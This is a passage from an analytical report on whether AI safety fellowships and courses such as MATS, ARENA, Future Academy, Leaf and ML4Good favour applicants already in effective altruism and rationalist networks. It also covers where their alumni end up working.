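No published MATS table reports whether applicants belonged to the effective altruism or rationalist communities. MATS did collect several kinds of information that are more likely to count in favour of insiders. The table gives the share of each group of applicants that at least one stream ranked in summer 2026.

| Group | Applicants | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|
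| Had a referee from an AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% |
| Had no such referee | 1,953 | 7.2% |
| Bottom fifth for agreement with MATS's ordering of AI risks | 449 | 3.8% |
| Top fifth for agreement with that ordering | 423 | 15.1% |
| Had applied to MATS before | 567 | 15.2% |
| Were applying for the first time | 1,633 | 6.2% |

A referee is the most direct sign that an applicant already knows someone in the field. Applicants could name up to two, and MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* used an AI system to sort them by employer. People with a referee from an AI safety organisation were 2.7 times as likely to get ranked as everyone else. That overstates the difference, because 412 applicants had no referee on record, often because MATS had rejected them early. Among the remaining applicants, streams ranked 8.9% of those whose referees all came from elsewhere, and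 those with a safety referee were 2.2 times as likely to get ranked.

Even so, 140 of the 189 ranked applicants (74%) had no referee from an AI safety organisation, so an applicant doesn't need a contact at one to get into MATS. But these 140 people weren't all outsiders, since an undergraduate who runs an AI safety group might well list two professors. An outsider could also have a safety referee from a single SPAR project they found through a search engine.

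Applicants with other kinds of referee did surprisingly well. Streams ranked 12.2% of those with a referee from government or a policy organisation and 11.3% of those with one from academic AI. The table shows that applicants with a government referee did better than those without one (8.3%), although the text associates government referees with lower success. Only applicants with a referee from an industry outside AI did worse than other applicants, at 4.4%. Many of them were probably changing careers, and MATS may have rejected them because they lacked research rather than contacts. Either way, they include many professionals least likely to have ties to the older networks.

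MATS also asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order and scored them out of 100 on how closely they matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 3.8% of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth, then 5.3%, 8.4%, 10.5% and 15.1% in each higher fifth. These scores are the closest measure in the data of whether applicants share the field's beliefs. MATS does not appear to have published the reference ordering, but an applicant who put biased hiring software above losing control of powerful AI would probably score badly.

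People who have spent years on LessWrong presumably find this question easier, but others can do well on it too. A public health official who worries about AI-designed viruses might give a similar answer, and anyone can read about the risks before applying. About 77 of the ranked applicants, or four in ten, came from the bottom three fifths, so disagreeing with the reference ordering did not rule people out.

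Prior engagement had much less effect than either of these. MATS asked applicants which types of AI safety activity they had done, such as taking a course or joining a research program, and counted how many types each person selected. This count predicted success barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.525, compared with 0.646 for agreement about risks. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect.

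This is encouraging for newcomers, but the count is crude because it treats a short online course the same as two years in a research program. How long people had been involved in AI safety was a somewhat better predictor, with an AUC of 0.597, though MATS had usable answers from only 1,235 people. A bug in the form also mixed up the questions about which courses and programs people had done, so MATS can't reliably tell from these answers whether people who had done ARENA or BlueDot did better than people who hadn't.

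Applying more than once seems to help a good deal. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* suggests in its text that most of the advantage disappears at stream review, but its table shows that streams still ranked 25.9% of returning applicants on the empirical track, against 14.6% of first-time applicants. The two groups had almost the same average central scores at that stage, 2.51 and 2.44, so the difference must come from something the score doesn't measure. Returning applicants may have written better answers or gained contacts and experience since their last attempt. People who had come close before may also have been more likely to try again. Outsiders who give up after one rejection would miss any benefit that comes from reapplying.

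### Skill or familiarity?

All these gaps could exist even if mentors ignored applicants' connections. AI safety organisations mostly take on people with strong research skills, so an applicant with a referee from one is likely to be a better researcher than average. Somebody who has thought hard about AI risks may also be more careful and better read. To separate the effects of skill and familiarity with the field, we would need to compare equally skilled applicants with different ties to it.

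MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tests whether other information improves on predictions from the central score for empirical applicants at stream review. Adding agreement about risks raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705, though the true improvement could be zero. Adding the number of types of prior engagement made no difference. So skill, as MATS scored it, may explain a good part of the pattern, at least among people who had already passed the central review.

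There is no similar test for referees. The referee analysis describes them as adding little to what other information already shows, but its statistical model included only facts about the referees, not the applicant's central score. The 2.2-fold advantage could therefore be due mostly to skill, to connections, or to mentors trusting a recommendation more when it comes from someone they know. That trust may be reasonable, since praise is easier to interpret when it comes from a referee the mentor has worked with than from a stranger in another field, but it still puts an equally good outsider at a disadvantage.

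The case for rewarding familiarity would be stronger if it made people better fellows, which MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examines for the ninth cohort. Mentors gave an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 to the 32 fellows who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, and 7.31 to the 54 who had none. Having such a referee did not help predict ratings once the analysis accounted for application review scores. Fellows with an academic referee from a science other than AI had the highest average, 7.90, but there were only nine of them.

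Even the small advantage for fellows with safety referees may partly reflect how the ratings are calculated. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* says that each rating is the average of four scores: domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. Insiders should do better on the last two almost by definition. A talented statistician who arrived knowing little about AI safety could get a lower rating despite doing excellent research.

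The ratings also show how hard it is to choose people from applications. In three earlier cohorts, all the information in fellows' applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in their ratings. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, so the data can't show how many rejected applicants would have done well. But if selectors often misjudge applicants, they have less reason to let a familiar referee decide a close case.

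The May 2026 collection nevertheless recommends showing safety referees more prominently to stream reviewers, describing them as the easiest way to tell whether a person is already in the field. It also recommends keeping the question about risks and replacing the list of prior activities with a question about what people have built, published or contributed in AI safety. It mentions a memo in which Chris Ackerman argued for selecting more strictly on commitment to AI safety. The new question might give MATS better evidence of motivation, but together these changes would probably make it harder for newcomers to get in. The case for highlighting referees is the weakest, because they gave MATS no extra information about how fellows would perform.

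### "Mentors choose the fellows"

MATS answers many complaints about its selection by saying that mentors make the choices. Rocket and colleagues wrote that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors also said that another fellow would take time away from their own work. A mentor who has an hour a week for each fellow has good reason to prefer someone who can start right away.

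MATS also selects cautiously. The retrospective quotes its reasoning: "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant." That makes sense when mentors' time is scarce, but it disadvantages outsiders more than insiders. A cautious mentor who is equally impressed by two applicants, but less sure about the one from an unfamiliar field, will take the other.

However, mentors don't all want the same thing. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the central score with 25 streams' rankings of their preferred applicants. A correlation of 1 would mean that a stream's ranking matched the score's order exactly, and −1 that it was the exact reverse. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.88, and seven were negative. Most streams ranked so few people that the individual figures mean little, but mentors clearly did more than follow MATS's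 formula. This gives unusual applicants more chances, because a mentor may value strengths that others overlook.

In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a recent mathematics and computer science graduate from the University of Virginia describes applying to nine streams for the autumn 2026 cohort and being accepted by one, the OpenAI safety team. The graduate had no machine-learning or AI safety experience on their résumé and scored only 435 out of 600 on a coding test. But they had several research papers, including one with a well-known mathematician, and were interning at a large technology company. They had the impression that their essay was the main reason they got the interview.

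The graduate's case shows that MATS and its mentors will accept someone with no formal background in the field. But the graduate may not have been an outsider, since they knew MATS by its reputation in the AI safety community, had studied some of the subject alone and wrote about the application on LessWrong.

The application was also a lot of work for a newcomer. The first form took about two hours, but the whole process took 35 to 40 hours. MATS had suggested 45 to 90 minutes for each essay answer. The graduate spent about two hours on each strong one, and said much of that time went to thinking through research ideas in a field they didn't know well. They had about a week to finish the essays and tests. An insider who already had a list of research ideas could have spent that week improving them.

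Mentors choose the fellows, but MATS decides who can be a mentor, and its central review now decides which applicants most mentors see. In a post on mentor selection, MATS described a "chain of trust", in which it chooses advisors, the advisors choose mentors and the mentors choose fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows, when MATS expected to have room for 80, so it could choose its mentors carefully. If the advisors mostly trusted people they already knew, the mentors would come from a fairly small circle, and those mentors' preferences would shape who got in.

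One mentor in the winter 2023–24 program told MATS that they knew, or were friends with, at least one applicant. MATS had the mentor score applicants systematically to guard against favouritism, which the mentor found to be a lot of work for little benefit. The precaution was sensible, but it depends on mentors reporting their friendships. In a field this small, a mentor may also know an applicant from a conference or a forum without thinking of them as a friend.

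MATS prioritises speeding up people who are already heading into AI safety over persuading others to join. Kidd called this "acceleration over conversion" in a comment written when MATS accepted about 15% of applicants. He wrote that training a researcher takes a long time and that there are few mentors to do it. MATS was already turning away skilled researchers and engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who couldn't find a better alternative.

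The fellows MATS admitted reflected that approach. At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked them what they would most likely have done that winter if MATS didn't exist. Rocket and colleagues reported that 24% would have done alignment research on their own and another 13% with a mentor, so more than a third were ready to do this kind of research without MATS. Another 21% would have been working at a technology company on something other than alignment.

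## Programs that set out to recruit outsiders or measured earlier exposure

ARENA aims its advertising at people who already know something about AI safety. By contrast, Future Academy, a six-month program that ended in April 2023, rejected dozens of applicants for being too involved in effective altruism already. Leaf, which runs online courses for teenagers, asks its students how much recent contact they have had with the effective altruism and rationalist networks. Future Academy and Leaf therefore have figures on earlier exposure, which the five main programs lack, but neither is purely an AI safety program.

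| | Future Academy, 2022–23 | Leaf, winter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 starters from about 400 applicants | 368 students from 3,901 applicants |
| Age | 18 to 32, average 24 | Teenagers |
| Place of AI | One of several global risks covered | Subject of one course in four |
| Selection | Two-stage written application; highly engaged effective altruists rejected | Questions about impact, and puzzle tests |
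| Measure of exposure | Hours spent on EA, and attendance at meet-ups | Contact with a list of EA and rationalist sources in the past three months |
| Result | 88% had under 100 hours and no meet-ups | Half had no contact; 6.4% had spent more than ten hours |

### Turning insiders away

Future Academy was the first program of Impact Academy, an educational organisation that wanted to attract promising people with "no to moderate knowledge" of EA and longtermism. Fellows met for four weekends, worked on a project with a mentor and had professional coaching, all for free. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* reports that 40% of fellows came from Southern and Eastern Europe and 56% were women, compared with 27% women in a 2020 survey of the EA community. These percentages fit the 25 people who started, as 10 and 14 fellows, rather than the 21 who finished.

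The 88% who counted as new to EA would be 22 of the 25. The limit for counting as new, a hundred hours, is generous, since it equals four of BlueDot's AGI Strategy courses. One fellow whose engagement Impact Academy describes as low had read a book and some articles and belonged to an EA Slack channel. Another had never heard of effective altruism. Both probably counted as new, although the first had found the movement without Future Academy's help.

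Rejecting highly engaged applicants also guarantees a high share of newcomers. We therefore can't tell from the 88% how many of the 400 applicants were new to EA, but the organisers did find at least 22 newcomers they thought worth admitting. That is useful to other programs, which might worry that there are too few good candidates outside the older networks. Finding some of them was also cheap. Impact Academy recruited at least three participants with an advertising budget of $2,000, or less than $700 each, and concluded that "eyeballs can be bought". The whole program cost about $11,000 per fellow.

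Future Academy then introduced these newcomers to effective altruism. The first module covered its core ideas, and the program ended with a trip to EAGx Nordics, an EA conference for 500 people. On average, fellows arrived knowing three people they could ask for good advice about their plans and gained another 14. The fellow who had never heard of EA helped start a local EA group. The fellow from the Slack channel had planned to work in ecosystem restoration, but by the end was looking for a job at a start-up working on existential risk or at an "EA-aligned" organisation.

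On the fifth test, ties formed afterwards, both had moved towards the older networks within six months, so how new they had been at the start would do little to reassure anyone who shares Ahmed's concerns. Three fellows also said they were less inclined to engage with the community after difficult experiences with an organiser, whom they found too pushy about EA ideas, among other things.

Future Academy also published a comparison with rejected applicants, which none of the 17 programs in the audit had done. It surveyed the 30 best rejected applicants, leaving out those it had rejected for being too involved in EA, and 14 replied. Four had done something similar instead. The organisers rated everyone's expected career contribution at 0, 1, 2 or 10 points and reported that the rejected group scored about 40% lower than the fellows.

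That gap is too large, because the fellows' total of 79 points covers all 25 people who started, while the comparison group's 46.5 points are scaled up to only 21 people. Per person, the comparison group scored about 2.2 and the fellows about 3.2, so the comparison group's score was 30% lower. The estimate is also fragile, since nearly two-thirds of the comparison group's points come from two respondents. The organisers did the rating themselves, and more than half of the rejected applicants didn't reply. Still, the comparison was a cheap first attempt, with only a $20 gift card offered to each person who answered.

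Impact Academy decided to keep targeting newcomers, but not exclusively. It thought the best mix would be about 20% moderately engaged effective altruists, 30% people whose thinking was already close to effective altruism, and 50% who felt "more like a bet". It reasoned that the more engaged participants could guide the others, and that the program could probably make a bigger difference to the least engaged.

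### Reaching people while they are at school

Leaf looks for exceptional teenagers who want to work on global problems. Its five-week courses cover moral philosophy through mathematics, biology, history, and the dangers of AI. It admitted only students in the UK until winter 2026, when its cohort came from more than 30 countries. Parents pay on a sliding scale, and about four in ten families paid nothing.

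Leaf selects for talent, agency, altruism and honesty, and its finalists (the students it accepts) score on average at the 91st percentile of adults on its puzzles. Knowing the field's vocabulary doesn't help with the puzzles, though it might help with the application questions about impact. Half of the finalists reported no exposure in the previous three months to 80,000 Hours, the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten, effective altruism (such as the EA Forum or an EA course), or Non-Trivial, a partner program for teenagers. 6.4% had spent more than ten hours with sources like these, which would be about 24 of the 368 students if they all answered.

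These figures suggest that Leaf reaches many students before the older networks do. But the other half had met at least one of these sources in just three months, which is surprisingly many, since most teenagers have probably never heard of any of them. Leaf gives the figure only for finalists, so it isn't clear whether its applicants are unusually well connected or its selection favours those who are. Some of the exposure may also be slight, because a student who had only looked at Non-Trivial's website could count as exposed.

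Leaf's recruitment may explain part of both results. In its report on its summer 2025 cohort, Leaf said it wanted schools, academic competitions and youth organisations to help it find students. A mathematics teacher who passes on an advertisement can reach a teenager who has never read an online forum. However, Leaf published that appeal on the EA Forum, so some of the teachers and parents who respond will be effective altruists.

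Like Future Academy, Leaf refers people to other organisations. Its winter application form offered newsletters from six of them, including 80,000 Hours, the Center for AI Safety and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Applicants signed up for roughly 7,000 subscriptions, an average of almost two each. Most applicants didn't get a place on a course, so Leaf may introduce far more teenagers to these organisations through its application form than through its teaching.

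Non-Trivial and Leaf (2026), a joint appeal for help with recruitment, reports that the two programs have traced the paths of more than 500 alumni. More than 40 of them, or roughly 8%, have been staff, organisers or fellows at an EA or AI safety organisation, including MATS, SPAR and the EA groups at Oxford and Berkeley. That is a high share for people who were recently at school. However, the appeal doesn't separate alumni who arrived with no exposure from those who were already reading the EA Forum, so most of the 8% could have been Forum readers before they joined.

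### Bootcamps for one region

ML4Good's bootcamps are much closer in subject to the five main programs. They last eight days, cover either technical AI safety or governance and strategy, and are free apart from travel. ML4Good began in France as a project of EffiSciences and held its first bootcamp there in 2022. Part of its technical curriculum comes from ARENA. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, puts its reach at about 250 students a year.

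ML4Good recruits for each bootcamp from the region where it takes place. For its April 2025 bootcamp in Colombia, it wanted people living in Latin America, and the listing *Spring '26 bootcamps* includes bootcamps in South Africa and Canada as well as France and Germany. According to the summer 2026 application form, the aim is to reduce travel and build regional communities. A student in Bogotá who could never afford a month in London has a realistic chance of attending, but needs good enough English, because ML4Good taught the Colombia bootcamp in English too.

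People who live far from Berkeley can still be insiders, though. In an interview with Gergő Gaspar on the EA Forum, Carolina Oliveira, who then worked for ML4Good, called it a challenge to reach people "outside of our existing bubble". She said ML4Good hadn't worked out what to say to new audiences or where to find them. The organisation planned 12 bootcamps that year, so adding locations had not solved the problem.

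Selection may also keep some newcomers out. ML4Good typically received 130 to 150 applications for each bootcamp, interviewed about 40 people for 15 minutes each and accepted around 20. Oliveira said the interviewers cared most about motivation and plans, which language models had made harder to judge from written answers. In its 2026 call, ML4Good also looks for people who have "taken a first step into AI Safety", such as finishing a BlueDot course, going to a university group's events or reading extensively, so its ideal participant already has some involvement in the field. ML4Good advertises on the EA movement's opportunities board and held an alumni meetup at EA Global London, a major EA conference.

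Regional bootcamps are cheap enough to experiment with. Oliveira put the average cost at €30,000, or about €1,500 per participant, and some had cost as little as €22,000. ML4Good could advertise a bootcamp only through a regional engineering association and see who attends.

Other regional programs also operate in new places with help from established organisations. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded a research fellowship in Cape Town that AI Safety South Africa led with the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative. The foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the organisers built on the methods of PIBBSS, an older AI safety fellowship, and received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports AI Safety Camp. These connections are little evidence of the fellows' own earlier ties. A Cape Town researcher might have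 joined because of the university's name without having heard of the funders. Data on participants' earlier ties is scarce for programs in Africa, Latin America and Asia, where it would be especially useful.

### Recruiting under a company's name

An AI company can reach people who have never heard of MATS but use its chatbot every day and would like to work there. The Anthropic Fellows Program has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on safety research with mentors from Anthropic, and applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. Anthropic lists physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity among the fields of its successful fellows, and says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work at Anthropic full-time.

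Anthropic doesn't say how many fellows came from each field or whether they had ties to the older networks. It published the call on its Alignment Science Blog, whose readers are probably already interested in safety research, but news of it will spread much further because the program could lead to a job. The concern about prestige also seems strongest here. A physicist who applies mainly because Anthropic pays well could be a complete outsider, but the commenter who argued with Kidd would worry about that kind of applicant.

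OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and is open to researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline* reports that OpenAI puts research ability and technical judgment ahead of credentials. The fellowship's priorities include ethics and privacy as well as the oversight of AI agents, so it might suit people whom BlueDot would send elsewhere. However, it requires letters of reference, which may favour insiders. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Constellation also handles applicants' questions. Someone who applied because of OpenAI's name could therefore spend nearly five months among people from the older AI safety networks.

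### Asking about exposure

Exposure questions are easy to ask, but their wording greatly affects who counts as a newcomer. Under Future Academy's 100-hour limit, a person with 90 hours of reading would count as a newcomer, whereas Leaf would count a single recent visit to 80,000 Hours as exposure. But Leaf's three-month window would miss a student who read the EA Forum all last year and then stopped for exams. Its published list of sources also doesn't name LessWrong, so someone like Marta, who has read the site for six years, might truthfully report no contact.

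A program can also create the exposure it later measures. A teenager who applies to Leaf, signs up for the 80,000 Hours newsletter because of that application, gets rejected and applies again a few months later could then count as already exposed. Asking only about exposure that came before the applicant heard of Leaf would avoid this.

Applicants may also give inaccurate answers if they think the question affects their chances. They have a reason to understate their involvement if they know a program rejects committed effective altruists, and to overstate it if a program seems to favour familiarity. Organisers could ask every applicant but hide the answers from selectors. Asking everyone would also show whether selection raises or lowers the share of outsiders. The answers become more useful over time. BlueDot Impact's study of the 2022 cohort, for example, depended on what people had written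 in their applications.

### Region, age and brand

Future Academy and Leaf have the best figures for reaching outsiders, but it is hard to tell which of their choices produced those figures. Leaf's students are young, and a 16-year-old has had little time to find an EA or rationalist forum and no chance to join a university EA group. Leaf might get quite different results if it ran the same courses for 30-year-olds. Both programs also teach much more than AI safety, so a student who loves history can join Leaf without caring about AI.

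Future Academy selected applicants for being new to EA, but it also sought people from underserved regions and paid for advertisements. People applied between June and September 2022, before ChatGPT was released and FTX collapsed. Any of these could have affected who applied, and a class of 25 is too small to separate their effects. There is not yet a published figure on company fellows' earlier ties to EA or the rationalist community, so the effect of a company's brand on who applies is unknown.

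ML4Good is in a better position to find out. It runs similar courses in different places several times a year, and its 2026 form already asks applicants how they found it. If the form also asked about earlier contact with EA and LessWrong, ML4Good could compare courses in Colombia and France, or a bootcamp advertised through engineering schools with one advertised on the EA Forum. Countries differ in other ways, so the second comparison would be more informative, especially if ML4Good varied the advertising within one country and kept the selection rules the same.

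## Where alumni go and whether they join the older networks

Future Academy described some of the ties its fellows formed with the older networks, but the five main programs publish nothing comparable. They mostly count alumni's jobs, and a job doesn't show what someone believes or who their friends are.

A person's employer is not a reliable sign of whether they have joined the older networks. Suppose Marta, the invented physicist, takes a job at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government. Her employer has no roots in those networks, but she might share a flat with two people from her MATS cohort and go to EA conferences with them. An accountant at a small Berkeley alignment non-profit that grew out of the networks might work among LessWrong readers all day, then go home at six and never open the site. Most published figures would count Marta and might well leave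 out the accountant, but none would show that Marta had joined the networks and the accountant had not.

### MATS alumni

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS combines these two groups when it reports that 78% were working on alignment. Its statistics include only one respondent working on capabilities.

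People who had stayed in the field were probably more likely to reply. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were still working on alignment, the share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. The result also dates from when the field was much smaller. MATS wrote in 2023 that its scholars generally came from AI safety and EA communities, so many of the 78% were probably in the older networks before they joined MATS.

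The survey included one partial measure of participation in the rationalist community. Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, and the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post (45%). Some of those who posted there may have done so for years before MATS, and others may have used LessWrong only because other alignment researchers would read their work there. One alumnus hoped to do more than "get some LW upvotes" and see the result forgotten.

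MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. *Where do MATS alumni go?* covers 106 of the 123 respondents. The table below combines each program with its extension and shows numbers of people, calculated from the published percentages.

| Latest program attended | Respondents | At an AI safety organisation | At a frontier lab | Published since MATS | Received funding since MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
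| Fourth or fifth | 20 | 18 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| Sixth | 23 | 23 | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Seventh | 30 | 28 | 22 | 22 | 9 |
| Eighth | 33 | 32 | 31 | 12 | 7 |
| All | 106 | 101 | 86 | 68 | 49 |

The employer columns can't be used to tell where people work. They put 95% of respondents at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models), so at least 81 of the 106 people are in both columns. Some overlap makes sense, because a person on Anthropic's safety team could count as both. But all 18 people in the eighth program's extension are listed under frontier labs, even though that extension had only just begun. The classification may have picked up their mentors' employers or contain some other error.

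The survey's written summary doesn't resolve this. It gives the share at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+", but the lowest figure for any cohort in the table is 83%. It also lists connections and résumés as the benefits alumni mentioned most, but by its own count they mentioned research skill slightly more often than either.

The answers about publications and funding are easier to interpret because each was a yes-or-no question. Eighteen of the 20 respondents from the fourth and fifth programs had received funding since MATS, compared with seven of the 33 from the eighth, who had had little time to apply. Many alumni probably continued to rely on the older networks for money after MATS, because a few EA-linked donors supply much of the field's grant money. However, MATS doesn't say who provided the funding, and the analysis counts anyone who left the question blank as unfunded. The May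 2026 MATS collection recommends treating the whole survey as an upper bound.

In its recruitment post for the winter 2026 program, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that more than 200 were at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. MATS repeated the figure of about 80% in its post for summer 2026, by which time it had 446 alumni. Its more recent figure, 75% of those who graduated before 2026, includes another year of graduates, some of whom may still have been looking for work.

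The employers on that list have very different histories. RAND is an American think tank that dates from the 1940s. Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research are specialist safety organisations with much closer ties to the older networks. Anthropic is harder to classify because it has had EA-linked investors and staff since its early days but now hires from across the technology industry. MATS doesn't say how many of the 200 work at each organisation, so we can't calculate the share who work for employers rooted in the older networks. MATS has said it is preparing an updated impact analysis but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

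### ARENA and SPAR

One of ARENA's four stated goals is to "integrate participants with the existing AI safety community". It does this partly through its choice of speakers. In the last week of the eighth round, a MATS staff member and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, each gave a careers talk. Participants could also speak individually with alumni who now work in AI safety. A participant from an epidemiology department would therefore have learned about the job market mostly from people already established in the field.

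Six ARENA participants finished the program with confirmed jobs in AI safety, but they had their offers before it began. Another six were applying for particular jobs, and ARENA says two of these applications came about because the participants were in its London office. Eight more were actively looking for work in the field, and five planned to look later. The last participant was heading for work that combines AI safety with biosecurity.

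The two applications that began at the office are the clearest sign that ARENA affected where people went, though neither had led to a job by the end of the program. ARENA also found that 18 participants had changed their career goals at least partly, four of them significantly. It doesn't report whether newcomers changed their plans more than the eight people already in the field.

SPAR has no destination figures of its own. The closest figure comes from Kairos, which counted around 80 people who took full-time jobs in AI safety after any of its programs. Kairos had an AI agent look up everyone in its past records to find those who now work in AI safety, then checked each result by hand. This method doesn't rely on alumni answering surveys, and Kairos considers the count conservative. But Kairos doesn't say how many people it looked up, so we can't work out a placement rate. SPAR alone takes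 hundreds of mentees in a round, many of whom may still be at university.

Kairos counted only people at organisations it considers "mission-aligned", which it calls a relatively high bar. An alumna who worked on AI rules at a transport ministry or tested models for a bank might not qualify. The rule is sensible for a funder who wants more people at specialist safety groups, but it could exclude alumni who took what they learned to places where the older networks have little presence. Those alumni are some of the most interesting for judging how far the programs reach.

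Kairos adds that many of the 80 had interacted only with its own programs on their way into AI safety. This suggests they hadn't taken part in BlueDot or ARENA, but they could still have spent years in an EA group or on LessWrong, since neither is an AI safety program.

### Shared offices

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), where ARENA meets, houses researchers and training programs from several organisations. ARENA's participants rated the value of being there at 9.4 out of 10, and 21 of the 26 gave it a 10.

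Participants explained why in their comments. They heard about other people's research over shared meals and learned of opportunities they wouldn't otherwise have known about. One said they had met "types of people I never would have met otherwise". The drawbacks came mostly from the building's popularity, and included talks next to people's desks, noise, and delays at the new turnstiles. Several participants also thought the group would probably have grown closer if their accommodation had not been 40 minutes away.

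ARENA's participants are at LISA for only five weeks. MATS fellows often stay much longer. MATS offers a six-to-twelve-month extension after the main program, and 75 of the 98 researchers in the summer 2025 program continued into it. In its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, MATS described fellows working at LISA or at FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley, both of which held seminars, workshops and networking events. A fellow who completes the main program and the extension could therefore spend about nine to fifteen months mostly among other safety researchers.

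Some alumni stay after that. One alumnus in the 2024 survey had become a member of LISA through MATS, and wrote of having "various friends in different orgs and research groups" who pass on information. Through MATS, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the connections MATS asked about. More respondents called their peers a significant part of the program's value or the most valuable part (82%) than said the same of mentorship (72%).

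These offices probably help newcomers start working quickly, because researchers who are stuck can ask someone nearby and independent researchers have somewhere to work. One alumnus called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and doubted they would be as committed to the field without the people they had met. A newcomer who makes friends at LISA has joined the AI safety community, but not necessarily effective altruism. Some people there will be long-standing effective altruists, and others will be engineers who think of AI safety as their job. No survey of LISA's members appears to show the proportions.

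### From one program to the next

People also keep meeting the same organisations as they move between programs. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine of the more advanced fellowships. Excluding Pivotal, the table shows the four fellowships with the most profiles, followed by the total for all nine. GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, ERA is a fellowship in Cambridge, and Talos places people in policy jobs.

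| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

MATS fellows were about twice as likely to have done another fellowship beforehand as afterwards, which fits MATS's position near the end of the pipeline. Thirteen people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. In the 2024 survey, one alumnus was working on an AI Safety Camp project after MATS, and another had gone on to improve their machine-learning skills at ARENA.

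Clay was surprised that only 12.4% had done a fellowship before, and took it as a sign that the fellowships mostly recruit from outside the usual pipeline. That conclusion is probably too strong. As Clay points out, people are less likely to list a junior program on LinkedIn once they have done a more prestigious one, so the true share is higher. Someone with no earlier fellowship might also have taken three BlueDot courses and run a university AI safety group. Clay estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni.

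One member of MATS's staff came to AI safety from baseball. According to MATS's *Skylar Shibayama*, he studied statistics at Yale and spent seven years at the Seattle Mariners, working on in-game strategy and staff education. He then took part in BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, changed careers in 2025 and became a research manager at MATS, helping fellows with their projects. He was an outsider by occupation, but his biography doesn't mention how he first heard of BlueDot or whether he already knew people in the field.

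One of his colleagues took a longer route that began inside the older networks. He discovered AI safety through 80,000 Hours four months into a physics doctorate at Imperial College London, and left in early 2018 to become a software engineer. Six years later he took BlueDot's course. In 2025 he attended an ML4Good bootcamp, and he has also taught at ML4Good. He became a MATS fellow and stayed for the extension before joining the staff. At MATS he worked with Hobbhahn, a former MATS fellow who had helped found Apollo Research and returned as a mentor. Hobbhahn also spoke to ARENA's eighth cohort in two separate weeks, so a single alumnus can influence newcomers at several stages.

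MATS publishes biographies of about 70 staff. Twelve biographies mention taking part in, teaching at or working for BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, SPAR or an earlier round of MATS. Eight of these twelve people had taken a BlueDot course. Nine biographies, including two of those twelve, mention effective altruism, rationality, 80,000 Hours or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These are minimum figures, because people choose what to include. Kidd's biography, for example, leaves out the EA group he ran in Queensland.

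The other 50 or so include a physician who manages computing resources, a former actuary, and a finance chief who came from a wildlife charity. Some may well read LessWrong, but MATS now seems able to fill many roles with people from ordinary professions. This is some evidence that an organisation with EA roots can rely less on EA for staff as it grows. It is weaker evidence about fellows, because mentors choose them mainly for research, while roles such as finance chief don't require views on interpretability.

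Kairos wants to make it easier for people to move between organisations. It is testing Talent Commons, a database where programs and employers can share information about promising participants and job applicants who consent. An outsider who did well at SPAR could then come to an employer's attention without knowing anyone who works there. But employers who relied heavily on the database would find it even easier to hire from a few programs, and would be less likely to notice capable people who had never applied to any of them.

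### Government, universities and ordinary companies

Some alumni go on to work in places where few colleagues will have attended these programs. In MATS's 2024 survey, one was working on AI policy and wanted to continue in the US government, another had returned to a doctorate at Imperial with an idea from MATS, and a third was doing postdoctoral research unrelated to alignment but still thought about alignment in their spare time. Many respondents planned academic careers or were considering policy work.

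Alumni like these can also introduce AI safety to people the programs don't reach. One respondent had got more people at their university interested in alignment research, and said their adviser would teach a course on safety the following semester. The respondent thought this might not have happened without MATS. A student might take the course for credit and learn about the subject without ever visiting a forum.

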